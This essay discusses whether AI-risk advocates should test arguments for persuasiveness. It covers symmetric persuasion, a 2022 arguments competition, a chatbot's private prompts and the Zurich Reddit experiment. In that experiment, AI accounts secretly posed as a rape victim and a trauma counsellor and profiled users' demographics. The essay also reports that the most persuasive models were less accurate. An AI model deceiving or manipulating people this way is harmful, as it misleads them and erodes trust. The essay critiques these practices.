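He could randomise his requests instead. Suppose he wants 20 small changes from each company, such as publishing a test result or giving outside testers earlier access. For each company, he could pick ten at random to request this year and see whether the company makes those changes more often than the ten he hasn't yet mentioned. Six companies would give him 120 changes to compare, but fewer than 120 independent results, because agreeing to one request may make a company more or less willing to agree to the next.

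## Should arguments be chosen by how well they persuade?

Critics object that testing arguments for persuasiveness helps advocates win whether or not they are right. If a campaign tests 20 essays on AI risk and publishes the one that raises concern most, that essay may have worked because of a clear explanation, a frightening image or a misleading statistic, and the test score doesn't show which. A company that wants less regulation can run the same test to find the most reassuring essay, perhaps with a bigger budget.

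The objection is stronger when persuasiveness is less correlated with soundness. Suppose experts rate all 20 essays for soundness, and their ratings have a correlation of ρ with the test scores. The top essay will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above average in the test, so its expected soundness is about 1.9ρ standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.2, the winner would be expected to be slightly sounder than the average essay, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and if ρ is −0.2, it would be expected to be less sound by the same amount. A campaign could estimate ρ from essays it has already tested. The experiments on AI dialogue aren't reassuring, since the models that persuaded people best tended to be less accurate.

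### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* calls a method of persuasion an asymmetric weapon if it works better for people who are right. Its main example is careful debate, because under ideal conditions the side with the truth can present stronger evidence. A symmetric weapon works equally well whether or not its user is right. For example, a health agency can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, the films leave viewers no more likely to believe the truth.

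Alexander doesn't tell people to give up symmetric weapons, since their opponents will keep using them, but he thinks people who rely on them can only win by luck. The debates he recommends are slow and need two people who want to talk, respect each other and have no audience to impress. An advocate might be able to have such a debate with Ruth, but not with millions of voters.

A/B testing can find the most persuasive version of any claim, true or false. True claims may still have an advantage if readers can spot mistakes in the messages being tested. But the study of expert persuaders suggests that readers often can't, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

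A researcher could measure how far a method of persuasion favours the truth by having the same writers use it to argue for true and false claims on a subject with known answers, such as history. If their essays move readers 12 points towards the true claims and 4 towards the false ones, the method favours the truth. If the figures are 12 and 11, it barely does. The result might not carry over to AI risk, where readers can check fewer of the claims.

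### Why not testing doesn't solve the problem

Advocates who never run a test still choose arguments they think will convince people. An untested essay can mislead readers as easily as a tested one, and its writer is less likely to find out. In the AI Impacts polls, for example, asking readers to explain the text about expert opinion in their own words could have shown whether they mistook its 5% example for the experts' conclusion.

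The advocate can also have reviewers, including at least one well-informed sceptic, check the essays for accuracy and remove any that mislead before he tests how persuasive the rest are. If he then reworded the most persuasive essay, he would have it reviewed again.

True statements can mislead, so checking each sentence for accuracy isn't enough. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease, which drew attention away from smoking. Reviewers should also ask what a reader is likely to believe after finishing the essay. The test may also favour essays that leave out the best objection, so the advocate could require every version to include it. If he tells readers how many versions he tested, they can allow for the evidence having been filtered.

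### A competition for arguments

The 2022 AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments to convince policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers that AI risk is real and important. Entries could be paragraphs or one-liners of up to 25 words. The organisers said they would judge both effectiveness and "epistemic soundness", roughly whether the reasoning and evidence hold up. They asked for sources for factual claims and banned misleading arguments.

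One commenter still thought the project sounded awful because it paid for arguments that were convincing rather than true, paid only one side, and asked for one-liners. The ban on misleading arguments partly addresses the first complaint but not the other two, and a 25-word line has little room for an objection.

One of the organisers' sample lines quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The quote is accurate, but it gives little reason to think that people could lose control of AI. A policymaker might find it alarming only because she worries about Russia.

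Another contributor offered two versions of one argument. In the first, corporations are already superhuman intelligences, and they cause harm even when they do what shareholders ask. The second replaced corporations with governments and shareholders with voters. If a campaign tested both versions and compared the results by party, it might well end up sending each version to people who already distrust the institution it criticizes. Both analogies could be fair, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't know that the campaign had picked it to suit her politics.

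In one discussion, a participant noted that persuasion is easy to score, for example as a change on a five-point scale, and asked how to score clear communication. Another suggested a multiple-choice version of the intellectual Turing test, in which people would read an argument and then answer questions as someone worried about AI would. This participant thought that understanding the ideas behind the worry would make people more likely to share it only if those ideas were correct.

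That is too optimistic, because someone can understand a mistaken argument perfectly and still believe it. The forecasters who spent eight weeks together could summarise each other's case well but still disagreed. The commenter also suggested scoring short arguments by whether they lead people to read more. At worst, this would waste some readers' time.

### The chatbot's private prompts

MikhailSamin, who made the AI-risk chatbot described earlier, refused a reader's request to publish its prompts (the instructions that guide the model) because others could use them dishonestly. Another reader objected that Alexander's test is whether a tool is symmetric, meaning just as useful for false claims as for true ones. Almost any useful tool, the reader argued, would fail a test of whether someone could misuse it. The reply was that someone could easily make this tool symmetric.

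The reply is probably right, but keeping the prompts secret offers little protection against a well-funded opponent, who can write new ones. MikhailSamin says he tried to ensure that the model makes only valid arguments, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how strongly the prompts require this. He had already shared details of the setup with the team behind another AI-safety chatbot. He could show the prompts to independent reviewers, including a sceptic, without publishing them.

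The reviewers could also check whether the chatbot ever argues against too much certainty. One user told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded and should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded, which could only have made them more certain, since they already agreed that humanity should stop. A chatbot built to inform people should be able to tell someone who is 99% sure why they might be wrong.

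Another reader wondered whether language models argue better for AI risk or against it. A researcher could randomly assign people to this chatbot or to one prompted just as carefully to argue for the opposite conclusion. If both changed people's views by the same amount, the chatbot's success would be weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView who didn't know they were in an experiment. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, explains that software wrote 16 replies to each post and a model chose the best in a knockout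 tournament.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the post and a profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

To build the profiles, another model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. This intrusion made no clear difference to the results.

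According to the draft, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But the random assignment makes only the three AI groups comparable with each other, since human users chose which posts to answer. The researchers also dropped posts that their authors or moderators later deleted, which left 478. If unconvinced authors were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a change of view, but it doesn't show that the change lasted.

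Some of the replies came from AI accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum. The university's ethics committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

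The researchers told the moderators about the study only afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the study would have been unfeasible if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators complained to the university and told users about the study in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publishing the study. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

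The harm may extend beyond the people who received the replies. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still work if its users no longer trust that they are talking to people. Advocates who believe that humanity's survival is at stake could easily excuse a secret experiment as the Zurich team did, by citing the subject's importance, but they would risk confirming the suspicion that people who warn about AI will say anything to persuade others.

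### Consent and debriefing

Researchers may sometimes study people without first getting their consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth the loss of consent. Researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. In a community such as a forum or school, they need permission from whoever runs it.

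The Zurich study didn't have the moderators' permission, and Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category. The researchers could have studied at least part of the question in other ways. In the election experiments described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), researchers warned people that they would be talking to an AI, and the chatbots still moved some groups by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

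Even hidden persuasion can be tested without experimenting on an unsuspecting forum. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three conditions. In one, a custom-built chatbot quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The results suggest an advocate would gain little by hiding his aim. They don't contradict the Zurich team's results, because the Reddit users had asked for opposing arguments.

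A test of AI-risk messages can usually meet a higher standard than Hurst's minimum. The researcher can tell participants beforehand that they may read a one-sided text about technology, without revealing what she expects to find. Afterwards, she can explain which version they read, who paid for it and what critics say, and offer to delete their answers.

If a researcher plans a follow-up survey a month later, debriefing participants immediately will affect the result, because they will have read the critics' reply as well as the essay. She could wait to debrief them until after the last survey if every message is accurate and the risk is low. She shouldn't delay if the messages contain false claims, because even an immediate correction may not undo their effect.

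### Measuring understanding

Instead of choosing the essay that raises P(doom) most, a campaign could choose the one that leaves readers best informed. Each way of measuring this would miss something:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Questions about what the essay claims and why | Whether the claims are true |
| Stating the concerned view | Worried experts judge whether they would accept the reader's summary | Whether the reader can see the view's weaknesses |
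| Stating the best counterargument | Informed sceptics judge the reader's answer | Whether the reader gives the objection the right weight |
| Calibration | Whether events to which readers give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time | Whether readers are right about extinction, which nobody can score in time |

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts and perhaps a year of waiting. A quiz about AI with equal numbers of true and false statements would be quicker. Suppose readers of a control text rate the true statements 60% likely on average and the false ones 40%. If readers of essay A give 70% and 50%, the essay has made them believe both kinds of statement more readily, but the gap is still 20 points. If readers of essay B give 70% and 40%, the gap has grown to 30 points, so they are better at telling true from false.

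A campaign can game these measures too, for instance by putting the quiz answers in its essays, so someone else should write the questions after the essays are final.

The campaign should still measure P(doom), because if everyone understands an essay and nobody finds it worrying, advocates have reason to re-examine their argument. But the most persuasive essay may not be the one readers understand best. Suppose two essays are both accurate. The first raises P(doom) by four points, and its readers answer five out of ten comprehension questions correctly. The second raises it by three points, and its readers answer eight correctly. An advocate who needs signatures by Friday should still send Ruth the second, because the minister's other advisers will raise objections and she will have to answer them without him.
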